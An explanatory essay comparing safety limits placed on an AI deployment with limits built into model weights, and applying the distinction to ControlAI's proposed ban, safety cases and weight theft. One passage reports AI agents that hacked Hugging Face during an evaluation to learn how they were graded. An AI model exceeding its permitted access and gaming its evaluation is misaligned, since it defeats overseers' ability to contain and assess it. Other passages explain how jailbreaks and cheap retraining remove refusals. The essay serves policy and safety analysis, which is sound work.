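# Bounding an AI deployment versus bounding the model itself

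## Models, deployments and the proposed ban on unbounded AI

People who want to limit what an AI can do can put the limit either where the AI runs or in the model itself, meaning the file of numbers that training produces. A limit of the first kind is a deployment bound. For example, an engineer can cut the AI off from the internet, cap its spending, screen its answers before a user sees them and keep an off switch within reach. These limits stop working when somebody runs the same file on a different computer. A limit in the file, or model bound, would apply to every copy, if engineers could build one that lasted. Campaigners have asked lawmakers to ban "unbounded" AI in words that fit either kind of limit, and the two readings would outlaw very different things.

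### The file and what it takes to run it

Today's leading AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. The network takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them layer after layer, and produces a probability for each word fragment that might come next. The computer picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights, or parameters. During training, a program adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous body of text to improve the predictions, and later rounds train the network to give answers that people find useful. The developer then saves the weights to disk, and they usually don't change after that.

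The size of a model's file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a large memory stick and transfers over a one-gigabit office connection in about 19 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at the same precision, the capacity of an ordinary external drive. The holder of a file can shrink it by rounding the weights, with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes.

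To run the model, the holder must keep the weights in fast memory close to the processor, because the computer reads most or all of them for every word fragment it produces. Chips made for AI data centres commonly carry 80 gigabytes or more of such memory, so the 140-gigabyte model needs two or three chips and the 35-gigabyte version needs one. The holder also needs electricity and software that carries out the architecture, which specifies which operations to apply to which weights and in what order. The huge computing bills associated with AI pay for training and for serving millions of users, so someone running a copy for private use does not face them. The holder does not need the developer's cooperation either, because an ordinary weight file is inert data and cannot check which machine it is on.

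Few people would want to use a bare model, so an operator adds an interface, such as a chat window, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. The operator may also add filters on inputs and outputs, a database for looking things up, and tools such as a web browser. The operator then sets up accounts, logs, network rules and spending caps. A deployment is the model together with all these additions, running on particular hardware under a particular operator. One weight file can serve thousands of deployments at once, each with different additions.

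### Where the model stops and the system begins

Lawyers need a firmer line between models and systems, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for neural networks. It defines an AI model as trained parameters together with their architecture. It defines an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that joins these to any other components. A model alone is therefore never a system, because it has no contact with an environment.

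Sun and colleagues count something as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet both criteria. A system prompt meets neither, because it is an input and contains no parameters. A lookup database is a component, but it holds data rather than trained parameters. Adapters, which are small sets of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to a finished model to change its behaviour, are a less obvious case. Sun and colleagues include them in the model because they adjust its parameters and have no use by themselves.

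Filters are harder to classify. A list of forbidden words has no trained parameters, but many filters are small neural networks. When Sun and colleagues sort the parts, they answer "yes in some cases" for filters, but when they discuss European law, they treat filters as system components without qualification. Their rule for counting models probably reconciles the two answers. They treat trained parts as one model when the parts jointly produce a single result and cannot do so separately. A trained filter that reads finished answers can work separately, so it would be a second model inside the same system.

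When someone copies a model, how a component is stored matters more than whether it is classified as part of the model. A person copying the main weights can leave behind a filter stored in its own file or a detachable adapter, even though Sun and colleagues classify the adapter as part of the model. They drew their line to allocate legal duties, and it closely but not exactly matches the line between what is copied with the weights and what can be left behind.

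Existing rules are much vaguer. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the model definitions explained a model only by its relation to a system. Most of the official definitions derive from the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles other rule-makers have borrowed.

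The OECD's own use of "model" has changed over time. In 2019 its experts described a model as a representation of the outside world and one part of a system, in which a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD merged the two. Its diagram put the "AI model" where the operational logic had been, but its text still described a representation. By 2024 it was using "model" for a core component, for a representation and for any function from inputs to outputs, and it conceded that interpretations differ. This ambiguity does little harm in a discussion document, but it matters more in the European Union's AI Act, which is built on the same vocabulary and assigns separate duties to the providers of models and of systems.

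Companies also don't consistently separate models from deployments in their documentation. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering that is part of the product rather than the model.

Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that illustrate the confusion between deployments and models. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but any personal data that the weights had absorbed may well have stayed in them. The remedy changed the deployment, although the complaint was at least partly about the model. In the other case, from September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the companion app AlienChat of producing obscene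 material. The court held them responsible because their additions had drawn the behaviour out of the underlying model, so the blame fell on the deployment that had caused the behaviour.

### A ban on AI without a safety case

The demand for bounded AI comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas. In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti discussed the dangers of self-improving and unbounded systems in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The organisation then turned its ideas into short briefs for legislators.

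ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the version of its brief that is not tied to any one country, includes a prohibition headed "No Unbounded AIs". It says that "AI systems for which there are no safety cases" should not be "developed or deployed", and explains safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The prohibition does not list these capabilities, but elsewhere the brief names unauthorised replication, escape from a designated environment and autonomous self-improvement as dangerous. In ControlAI's brief for the United States, a stray negative reverses the prohibition, so that read literally it permits only systems for which nobody can make a safety case.

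Safety cases are an established practice in industries such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case for AI as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The developer typically writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The difficulty starts with limiting the argument to a particular context.

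Suppose a company has a model that can break into computer networks. It runs the model in a sealed data centre with no outside connection, and two employees check every output before it leaves the building. The company argues that the AI won't use its hacking ability, because it has no network to attack and no way past the staff. A regulator might reasonably accept that. If somebody then puts the same 140-gigabyte file of weights on a workstation with an internet connection, the argument no longer holds, because it depended on the data centre and the staff. A copy can end up on another computer through theft, open release, resale or redeployment by its operator.

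Whether the AI in the data centre was unbounded depends on whether the ban applies to systems or models. If it applies to systems, there are two here, one lawful and one not, and the company has complied. If it applies to models, the company never had an adequate case, because its argument was about the building rather than the model. ControlAI's wording supports both readings. A deployment has a setting that the company can argue about, but an AI may not yet have a deployment when it is developed, which suggests that "developed" refers to the model. "Won't use" is also ambiguous, because an AI may not use an ability due to its training or due to a locked door.

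The literature on safety cases covers both approaches. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI, sorts arguments into four groups: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. An argument from inability is that the AI cannot cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". A claim that broad, if true, should also hold on the workstation, at least until someone modifies the weights. An argument from control relies on the safeguards around the AI, so it holds only where those safeguards are in place. ControlAI's sentence does not require one kind of argument over the other.

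A related definition is stricter about ability but leaves the same gap. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, calls an AI system unbounded when nobody can put a justified upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. This definition depends on what the AI could do, whereas ControlAI's depends on what it will do. Mateusz then distinguishes the model from the "joint system" around it. Tools can expand a model's capabilities and monitoring can reduce them, and the joint system determines the effects that matter.

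That partly favours the company with the sealed data centre. But Mateusz adds that outside measures work only if the model is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them. So the company's argument about its building also depends on the weights, because the model must be unable to talk or hack its way out.

For some AI, it makes no difference whether the ban applies to models or to deployments. AlphaFold, one of Mateusz's examples, predicts the shapes of proteins and will not cause an existential catastrophe by itself, no matter whose computer it runs on. The ambiguity matters for general models, whose useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate.

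### The licences and the 2026 bill

The rest of ControlAI's brief does not make clear which reading ControlAI intended. It proposes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would have to present plans for managing the risks, including shutdown procedures. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, chiefly so that modifications that make the model more capable are checked. Approval would be automatic if there was no significant upgrade.

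A facility at the compute limit of 10^17 FLOP per second, running at full capacity, would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training limit. The compute licence is therefore a reasonable way to catch unlicensed training, but a poor way to catch copies of a model, because the two or three chips that run a 70-billion-parameter model fall well below the compute limit. None of the three licences covers holding weights, and whether the person running the model would need an application licence depends on whether using an unmodified model counts as developing an application.

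ControlAI intends its prohibitions to extend below these thresholds. It introduces them as rules for "models" but words most of them as rules for "AI systems", an inconsistency that Sun and colleagues also found elsewhere. Besides unbounded AI, the list prohibits superintelligence, AIs that improve other AIs, and systems able to escape "their designated environments", a phrase that assumes someone has already placed the AI in an environment. A regulator could punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting the systems and prosecuting the developers.

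ControlAI's more recent legislative text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, does not mention unbounded AI or require a safety case. ControlAI wrote this 2026 draft for the United Kingdom with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill of that name in September 2026, but its prospects are poor. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government will not back it either, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security.

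The draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate an artificial superintelligence system. ControlAI defines this as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to displace, subvert or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft defines "AI system" but not "model". The sealed data centre example therefore raises the same problem here, because whether an AI "can" do such damage may depend on what it is connected to.

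The section on penalties requires the court to order the forfeiture of weights, but only after a conviction for one of the main offences. The order covers the weights involved and "any copy, derivative, or backup", all of which must then be destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence. It has no effect on files that a British court cannot obtain, and the draft contains no separate offence of possessing the weights. Someone who runs a copy wholly outside the United Kingdom, with nobody in the country directing the work, commits no offence under the draft.

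## Bounds on one deployment and bounds on every copy

The company's argument was sound for its sealed data centre but did not cover the file. The notation below states the claims about the building and the file exactly, so that they are easier to keep apart, but nobody can yet compute the quantities in it for a large AI model.

### The two definitions

Let w be a set of weights and e the environment in which somebody runs them. The environment is everything outside the weights, including the chips, network connection, system prompt, tools, filters, staff and users. Let R(w, e) be the set of outcomes the AI could bring about in that environment, across every input it might receive and every token it might sample. Let B be the set of outcomes that a regulator, or whoever else sets the limit, allows.

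A deployment bound is a claim about one set of weights in one place. If e₀ is the sealed data centre, the claim is:

R(w, e₀) ⊆ B

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely within", so everything the AI could bring about in the data centre is something the regulator allows.

A model bound covers many surroundings, and it covers altered versions of the weights too. Let E be a class of surroundings, such as all office computers with an internet connection. Let c be the modification budget, meaning the money, data, computing and skill that a holder might spend on changing the weights. If m is a modification and m(w) is what the weights become, the claim is:

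R(m(w), e) ⊆ B, for every e in E and every m that costs at most c

A model bound implies the deployment bound if e₀ belongs to E and leaving the weights unchanged counts as a modification that requires no resources. Running the original weights in the data centre is then one of the cases the model bound covers. The condition on E is easy to overlook, but a bound established for office computers does not apply when an operator connects the model to the controls of a chemical plant.

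A bound on one deployment does not imply a bound on every copy of the model. If somebody copies the weights from a data centre to a workstation, a bound on the data centre still holds, but it does not cover the workstation.

In practice, developers can't show that a bad outcome is impossible, because the network gives almost every word fragment some probability. They can only limit how probable the outcome is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example in which a system's risk is unacceptable if it has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Whether a system meets such a limit depends on how many copies are running. If a thousand deployments each stay just under the limit, their combined risk could approach one in ten thousand a year.

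### Why the surroundings and the budget need limits

No model bound can hold if the budget for modifying the model is unlimited. Suppose someone with budget T could train a network of the same architecture to do something outside B in surroundings that belong to E. Anyone with w and the same budget could train that network and replace every number in w with the new network's numbers. The result counts as a modified version of w, and it breaks the bound however carefully the developer trained the original, because nothing of the original is left.

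There is no natural line between modifying a model and overwriting it. Someone who holds the weights can continue training for an hour, a week or as long as the original run took, and the weights may move further from their starting values throughout. With a stated budget, there is no need to decide when the old model has ceased to exist.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) concede in *Position*, a paper on limiting what AI models can do, that removing an ability may not be enough against a "resource-unbounded adversary" who has the weights and the training data. They still think it is worth making the ability hard to recover, because most adversaries have limited resources.

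Therefore, no model bound can withstand a budget above T, and T falls as training gets cheaper. Once somebody publishes another model that can do the forbidden thing, T falls almost to zero, because the holder of w can download that model instead.

A model bound must also limit E, because otherwise the surroundings could include a textbook that a user pastes into the conversation, or an expert who dictates every step for the AI to write up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, acknowledges that when developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, people can get around this by supplying the knowledge when they run it. An honest model bound therefore specifies both E and c. A company that claims only that its model "cannot" help anyone make a biological weapon specifies neither.

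A hypothetical example in *Safety cases for frontier AI* comes closer. The developer of a trillion-parameter model trained with 10^26 FLOP writes a safety case that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again). The case also allows for further training with about a tenth of the original compute. Beyond those margins, the developer must write a new case. The training allowance is generous, since a tenth of 10^26 is 10^25, the level above which ControlAI would require a training licence. But the duty to write a new case falls on the developer, and someone who has stolen the weights can use up the whole margin without telling anyone.

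A wide E also makes a bound harder to establish, as safety engineers know from other industries. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers normally judge a product in the setting where people will use it. In a care home, a humanoid robot works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need to disable its autonomy before starting work.

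The car-industry standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a part without knowing its final use, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report that this was difficult even for a flat electric motor. The engineers had to consider every arrangement a carmaker might choose, such as a motor at every wheel, one on the back axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. People can connect a general-purpose AI model to far more things than they can a motor.

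### Ten measures and the copy test

You can tell whether a measure bounds one deployment or every copy by checking whether it would still limit what the AI can do if someone ran an unchanged copy of the weights on their own computer.

The table applies this test to ten common measures. An allow-list specifies the only tools the AI may use. An output classifier is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that screens answers for forbidden content. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out from the start.

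| Measure | Where it is | Does it hold for an unmodified copy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Cables and firewall rules at one site | No. The new machine has its own connection. |
| Spending cap | The operator's payment accounts | No. The new holder uses other accounts. |
| Tool allow-list | The software that passes the AI's requests to tools | No. The new holder chooses the tools. |
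| Customer checks | The operator's sign-up process | No. The new holder never signs up. |
| Output classifier | Usually a second model with its own file | No, unless the new holder copies it and runs it. |
| System prompt | Text that the operator's software sends first | No. The new holder writes another or does without. |
| Refusal training | The weights | Yes, to the extent that it worked before. |
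| Unlearning | The weights | Yes, to the extent that it worked before. |
| Filtered training data | The weights, as a gap in what the model has learned | Yes, until somebody supplies the missing material. |
| Encrypted weights | The stored file and its key | Yes without the key, because the copy will not run. No with it. |

Unlike the other methods, encrypting the weights limits who can run the AI rather than what it can do once it is running. Anyone who obtains the key gets the whole model. Whether the hardware can keep the key from the machine's owner is a separate engineering problem.

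The first six measures are absent from the new holder's copy, so a thief does not need to get around the spending cap or the system prompt. For refusal training, unlearning and filtered data, a "yes" in the table means only that the measure stays in place if the holder spends nothing on removing it. Experiments are needed to measure how much a holder would have to spend to undo it, and for some methods the amount is very small.

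Siddiqui and colleagues classify such measures by the stage at which a developer applies them, which matches the table quite well. Data-based control changes the training data. Learning-based control changes the weights through training, including refusal training and unlearning. System-based control surrounds the finished model with prompts, filters, monitoring and rules about tools. They call all three "capability control", and argue that developers should treat it as a separate goal from alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, so attackers can exploit it by presenting a harmful request as an educational one, whereas capability control would forbid certain things whatever the context.

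The most dependable measures in the survey are also among the least portable. Training methods are probabilistic, so a developer can't be certain of the result, but some system-based methods can give a guarantee. In information-flow control, for example, software labels each piece of information that reaches the model by how much the operator trusts it, then uses those labels to label the model's output. The operator can then set a rule that blocks any bank transfer influenced by an untrusted web page. The rule works whatever the weights contain, but only on computers running that software, and only if somebody supplies reliable labels. Tracing the influences can also take more computation than producing the answer.

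Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining all three layers, with the emphasis depending on the use. They consider control of the training data the strongest defence for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can bypass the system around the model and retrain the refusals away. They also warn that a model may reconstruct missing knowledge from harmless pieces, and they recommend system-level controls against this. That recommendation works poorly for open-weight models, because the people most likely to coax a downloaded model into reconstructing dangerous knowledge can also run it without those controls.

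The Frontier Model Forum's review of current practice reports that developers rely more on measures they apply after deployment than on removing abilities from models, because they can implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably. That reason is sensible, but it also means that the industry has its best evidence for measures that don't bind every copy of a model.

### Cases the test does not settle

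AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in a discussion of open-weight systems that developers sometimes publish a filter together with the weights. Businesses can then use the filter without building their own, but anyone can still run the weights without it. The filter is therefore still a deployment bound, and it becomes part of a model bound only if E excludes everyone who would switch it off.

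Activation steering affects only the deployment that uses it, even though it intervenes inside the network. An engineer finds a pattern in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to some behaviour, and the software that runs the model strengthens or weakens that pattern during use. The model file on disk doesn't change, so a thief who copies it gets the unsteered version.

Refusals are in the weights, so every copy starts with them, but carefully worded requests can get past them without any modification. A bound that rests on refusals can therefore fail at a budget of zero if E includes hostile users. If E includes only ordinary users, the bound may hold for the original weights and still fail at a tiny budget. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the number of harmful examples needed to retrain refusals away is "sometimes just dozens". AISI points out that auditors who only send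 inputs and read outputs can't assess the risks that come from modifying a model, so they need access to the weights. Input and output tests can support only a bound with a budget of zero.

Some abilities belong to the system rather than the model. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication will get it right with a calculator, and one that loses track of a long job may finish it with scaffolding that keeps notes. A developer who tests only the bare model can easily underestimate what a copy will do after somebody adds tools.

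Extra computing at run time has a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 1% of its attempts, and the person running it can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. A company that sells access can limit each customer to a few attempts a day, but someone with a private copy can continue for as long as they can pay for the computing. Repeated attempts don't change the weights, so they don't count against the modification budget. The description of E should therefore include how much computing the holder can use, as well as which tools.

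### The argument that safety is not a model property

The copy test seems to favour putting limits into the weights wherever possible. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that such limits can do much less than people expect. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and one can set out the argument in four premises:

1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who asked for it and what they do with it.
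2. The model doesn't know these facts, and a person with bad intentions can withhold them.
3. A model that can't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one must either help in both or refuse in both.
4. For most useful abilities, refusing in both cases costs too much.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. They regard jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's training, as potentially fixable, but think the problem would remain even if developers fixed them all.

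Their clearest example is phishing, where a criminal's email lures the recipient to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model never sees the page or attachment. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

Disinformation works in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of the news, then add misleading context.

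The biological example is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet. They thought the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions that came up during this work would be about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure that a model couldn't assist a bioterrorist, a developer would have to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering.

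That is a very strict standard. Siddiqui and colleagues would forbid something much narrower, such as detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. A model with that limit could still help a terrorist with general laboratory skills, but it would be less useful to them than a model without the limit, and most biologists would lose little.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They consider it important to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images of people who have not consented, but withdrew the example when a reader objected that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. Developers can prevent such images only by blocking all intimate images. Many accept that restriction, although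 hardly anyone would accept a model that refused to write email.

They think the argument applies "less strongly" to many failures other than misuse, such as bias and accidents. They say it makes sense to study the model itself when people are harmed by relying on bad legal or medical advice, since some models give more wrong answers than others.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. The premise about missing information is true of a single request, but a company that hosts a model can find out more. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same problem and proposes that providers verify users and give only verified ones access to outputs with both good and bad uses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can examine the hundreds of requests an account has made, or trace an attack back to the account afterward. They consider this far easier than building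 safety into the model, and count it as an advantage of keeping models closed. But someone with a private copy has no account to verify and sends no logs to the developer.

The premise may also become less true as AI does more of the work. An agent that studies the victim, writes the email, takes over the account and removes the traces has access to most of the evidence, while a model that writes only the email has no information about where the link leads. The attacker can still hide the purpose by dividing the job among separate sessions, though this is less convenient.

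The disagreement is mostly about how much legitimate use is lost when a model refuses. That loss is intolerable for email, acceptable for nude pictures, and disputed for biology and computer security. Model bounds are still possible, since a model that can't write at all can't write phishing emails, but the argument shows that some limits are a poor choice for B. For example, nobody can train a model to guarantee that no one loses money to fraud, because the outcome depends on events the model has no information about. A limit on a particular kind of content is more promising if people can recognise the content without knowing who asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions are mostly of this kind, and so is the rule about lethal pathogens.

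Some of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are not deployment bounds either. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which protect the person under attack. These work equally well no matter whose computer generated the email, so they pass the copy test even though they are outside the model. A thief who takes the weights escapes the operator's filters and customer checks, but the thief's emails still have to get past the scanner. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this approach places a great burden on the rest of society. For example, even people who never use AI have to adapt to convincing fake video.

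### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that intervening directly on the model can sometimes improve safety, and that at other times it makes sense to intervene on the system or the context of deployment. He writes that choosing well takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful.

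This contradicts the title of the 2024 essay more than its contents. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that aligning models is not useless and named cases where it is important. They asked whether one can judge safety by looking at the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether it is worth working on the model. A person could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second, just as a car's brakes are worth having even though they don't make it safe with a drunk driver.

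O'Keefe's position is stronger for copies than for hosted services. A company with good monitoring may gain little from training the model to refuse one more kind of request. But once a copy is on someone else's computer, the only developer precautions that remain are those in the weights. Work on the model is therefore more valuable in that case, though it is no more likely to succeed.

### Unable, unwilling and prevented

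"Safe" can mean that an AI lacks a dangerous ability, that it declines to use one, or that something outside it blocks that use. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine what it shares. The article reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts despite the models' guardrails. A model that gives little help on such a test may know little, or it may know a lot and refuse, and the two would look alike until someone trained the refusals away.

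Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. They add that current tests often don't show which has happened, and that abilities researchers thought they had removed have sometimes come back. "Unable" therefore also needs a stated E and c, because an AI that is unable to do something today, on this computer, may be able to do it after a week of training.

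Safety cases depend on the same distinction. The example in *Safety cases for frontier AI* is an argument from inability, in which the developer lists capability limits and presents test results to show that the system stays below them. But the scope of the case is a particular deployment, where anyone with a free account can reach the model over the internet, and an AI assistant monitors their activity and reports suspected violations to staff. A stolen copy would be outside that scope. The argument might still hold for the copy, because it depends on what the model cannot do, but a regulator's approval of the case would not cover the copy.

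A developer can also write a safety case for a much wider context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts publishing the weights as a form of deployment, and says the context may include many people using the system in open-ended ways. A case for open release would have to cover every computer that runs the model and any changes people make to the weights. The developer would in effect be arguing for a bound on the model itself, and could not appeal to staff or monitoring.

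Companies with strong models have been moving in the other direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a report on its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of measures against risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In it, the company argues that its safeguards are good enough to make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. This claim rests on the company's precautions and does not require the model to lack dangerous knowledge. Stein-Perlman (2025) described this as a wider change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. By "load-bearing" he means that the claim of safety would fail without the safeguards. He considers misuse through the companies' own services a relatively minor problem. He thinks theft of the weights and misaligned AI are much larger problems, and that the companies are much less prepared for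 them.

A safety case that depends on safeguards also depends on custody, meaning exclusive control over who can read and copy the weights. McDermid and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's safety framework as having one set of measures for deployment and another to stop the weights from leaking, since a leak could let others exploit the model's full capability.

McDermid and colleagues also suggest that AI developers borrow the concept of common cause failure from older engineering fields. In a common cause failure, a single event such as a flood disables several parts of a system at once. The concept applies well to deployment bounds. A company might list network isolation, a spending cap, customer checks and two classifiers as five layers of protection. These may work as five separate layers against a dishonest customer, but a thief who copies the weights escapes all of them at once,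 and would also escape a sixth layer of the same kind.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan say in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 essay was about people misusing AI. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they consider AI agents that misbehaved on their own. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that alignment alone is not enough to prevent such incidents. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented this one, and that extra money would probably achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They use "control" to mean security for AI agents, which consists largely of bounding deployments.

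They say control still needs more research, practical tools and changes in how companies work if it is to keep up with more capable agents. They also revise their views from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They now think they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

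The Hugging Face incident supports their view that control is valuable, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and could have contained them better. It also shows that a deployment bound can fail while the developer still holds the weights. It doesn't show that control would help with a copy whose holder doesn't want to contain it, since better control at OpenAI would have no effect on that copy.

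Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan come closer to that problem in their other 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. They call alignment only one part of a broad set of defences, and want resilience, the ability of the rest of society to withstand attacks and accidents, to become central. Resilience applies the same approach as the email scanner on a larger scale. It works even against copies that nobody controls, but each kind of attack needs its own defence, and somebody has to build it in time.

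Some developers hope to bound the model as well. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its plan for preparing both the model and the world around it for the release of weights. The company would release models in stages and support defenders, because it can't take a release back. It is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. If they can, a model could remain useful for nearly everything else without the dangerous capabilities, and the serious drawback of refusal in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would no longer apply to those capabilities.

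## What is left of a bound when a copy leaves its operator

A copy can leave its deployment in four ways: theft, resale, redeployment by the same operator, or an open release like the one Thinking Machines is preparing. What remains of a deployment bound depends on which of these happened and on who runs the copy afterwards.

### One deployment and four exits

A hypothetical firm sells an AI service that finds security flaws in its customers' code. Its machines have no internet connection, and the AI can use at most 500 chip-hours of computing a day. An allow-list limits the AI to two tools, one for reading code and one for running tests. An output filter blocks answers that contain a working attack, and a supervisor has an off switch. The table shows what happens to these five bounds when the weights leave the deployment.

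| | Theft | Open release | Resale | Redeployment by the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | Ends. Only the thief could restore it. | Ends. Each downloader chooses. | Ends. The buyer can restore it, and a contract can require it. | Ends if the new product needs the web. |
| Daily computing cap | Ends. The thief's budget replaces it. | Ends. Each downloader's budget replaces it. | Ends. The buyer can set a new one. | Ends. The firm can set a new one. |
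| Tool allow-list | Ends. The thief picks the tools. | Ends. Each downloader picks the tools. | Ends. The buyer can adopt the old list. | Ends. The firm can write a new list for the new job. |
| Output filter | Ends, unless the thief also takes the filter and runs it. | The firm can publish it, but any downloader can leave it out. | The firm can sell it with the weights, but the buyer has to run it. | The firm can reuse it, after testing it on the new job. |
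| Off switch | Stops the firm's machines but not the thief's. | Each holder can stop only their own copy. | The buyer has one for its own machines. | The firm can install one for the new product. |
| Who answers for the copy | The thief, if anyone finds them, and perhaps the firm for poor security. | Unsettled. | The buyer for its use, and the seller for what it promised. | The firm. |

If someone stole a copy of the model, an inspector would still find all five bounds in order at the firm's data centre, but the stolen copy would be running elsewhere without any of them. The firm may never find out about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original where it was.

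A buyer is much more likely than a thief to rebuild the bounds, because a buyer has its own customers and a contract to keep, and the seller can hand over the filter and the allow-list along with the weights. But the seller can't easily tell whether the buyer runs the filter or deletes the weights when the licence ends. The buyer's staff also add to the number of people who could leak the weights.

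Redeployment by the same firm is the easiest case to fix but probably also the easiest to overlook, because no file leaves the company and so nothing prompts anyone to check. Suppose the firm turns its code checker into an assistant that answers customers' emails. The assistant needs the internet, so the firm deliberately removes the bound on internet access. It may drop other bounds by accident if the new team assumes that the old service's safety case covers the model.

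*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that two products Anthropic ran in June 2026 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected cybersecurity partners. The help a user could get with exploiting a software flaw therefore depended on the product. A thief who took the weights behind Fable 5 would not have its separate safety classifiers, so the stolen copy would probably be closer to Mythos 5.

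### Control, sight, correction and withdrawal

An operator who hosts a model can control who uses it and for what, see what they do, correct it after a mistake, and withdraw it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) similarly writes that developers who keep the weights can revoke access, monitor use, update the safety filters or shut the system down, and that they lose all these options when they let people download the model.

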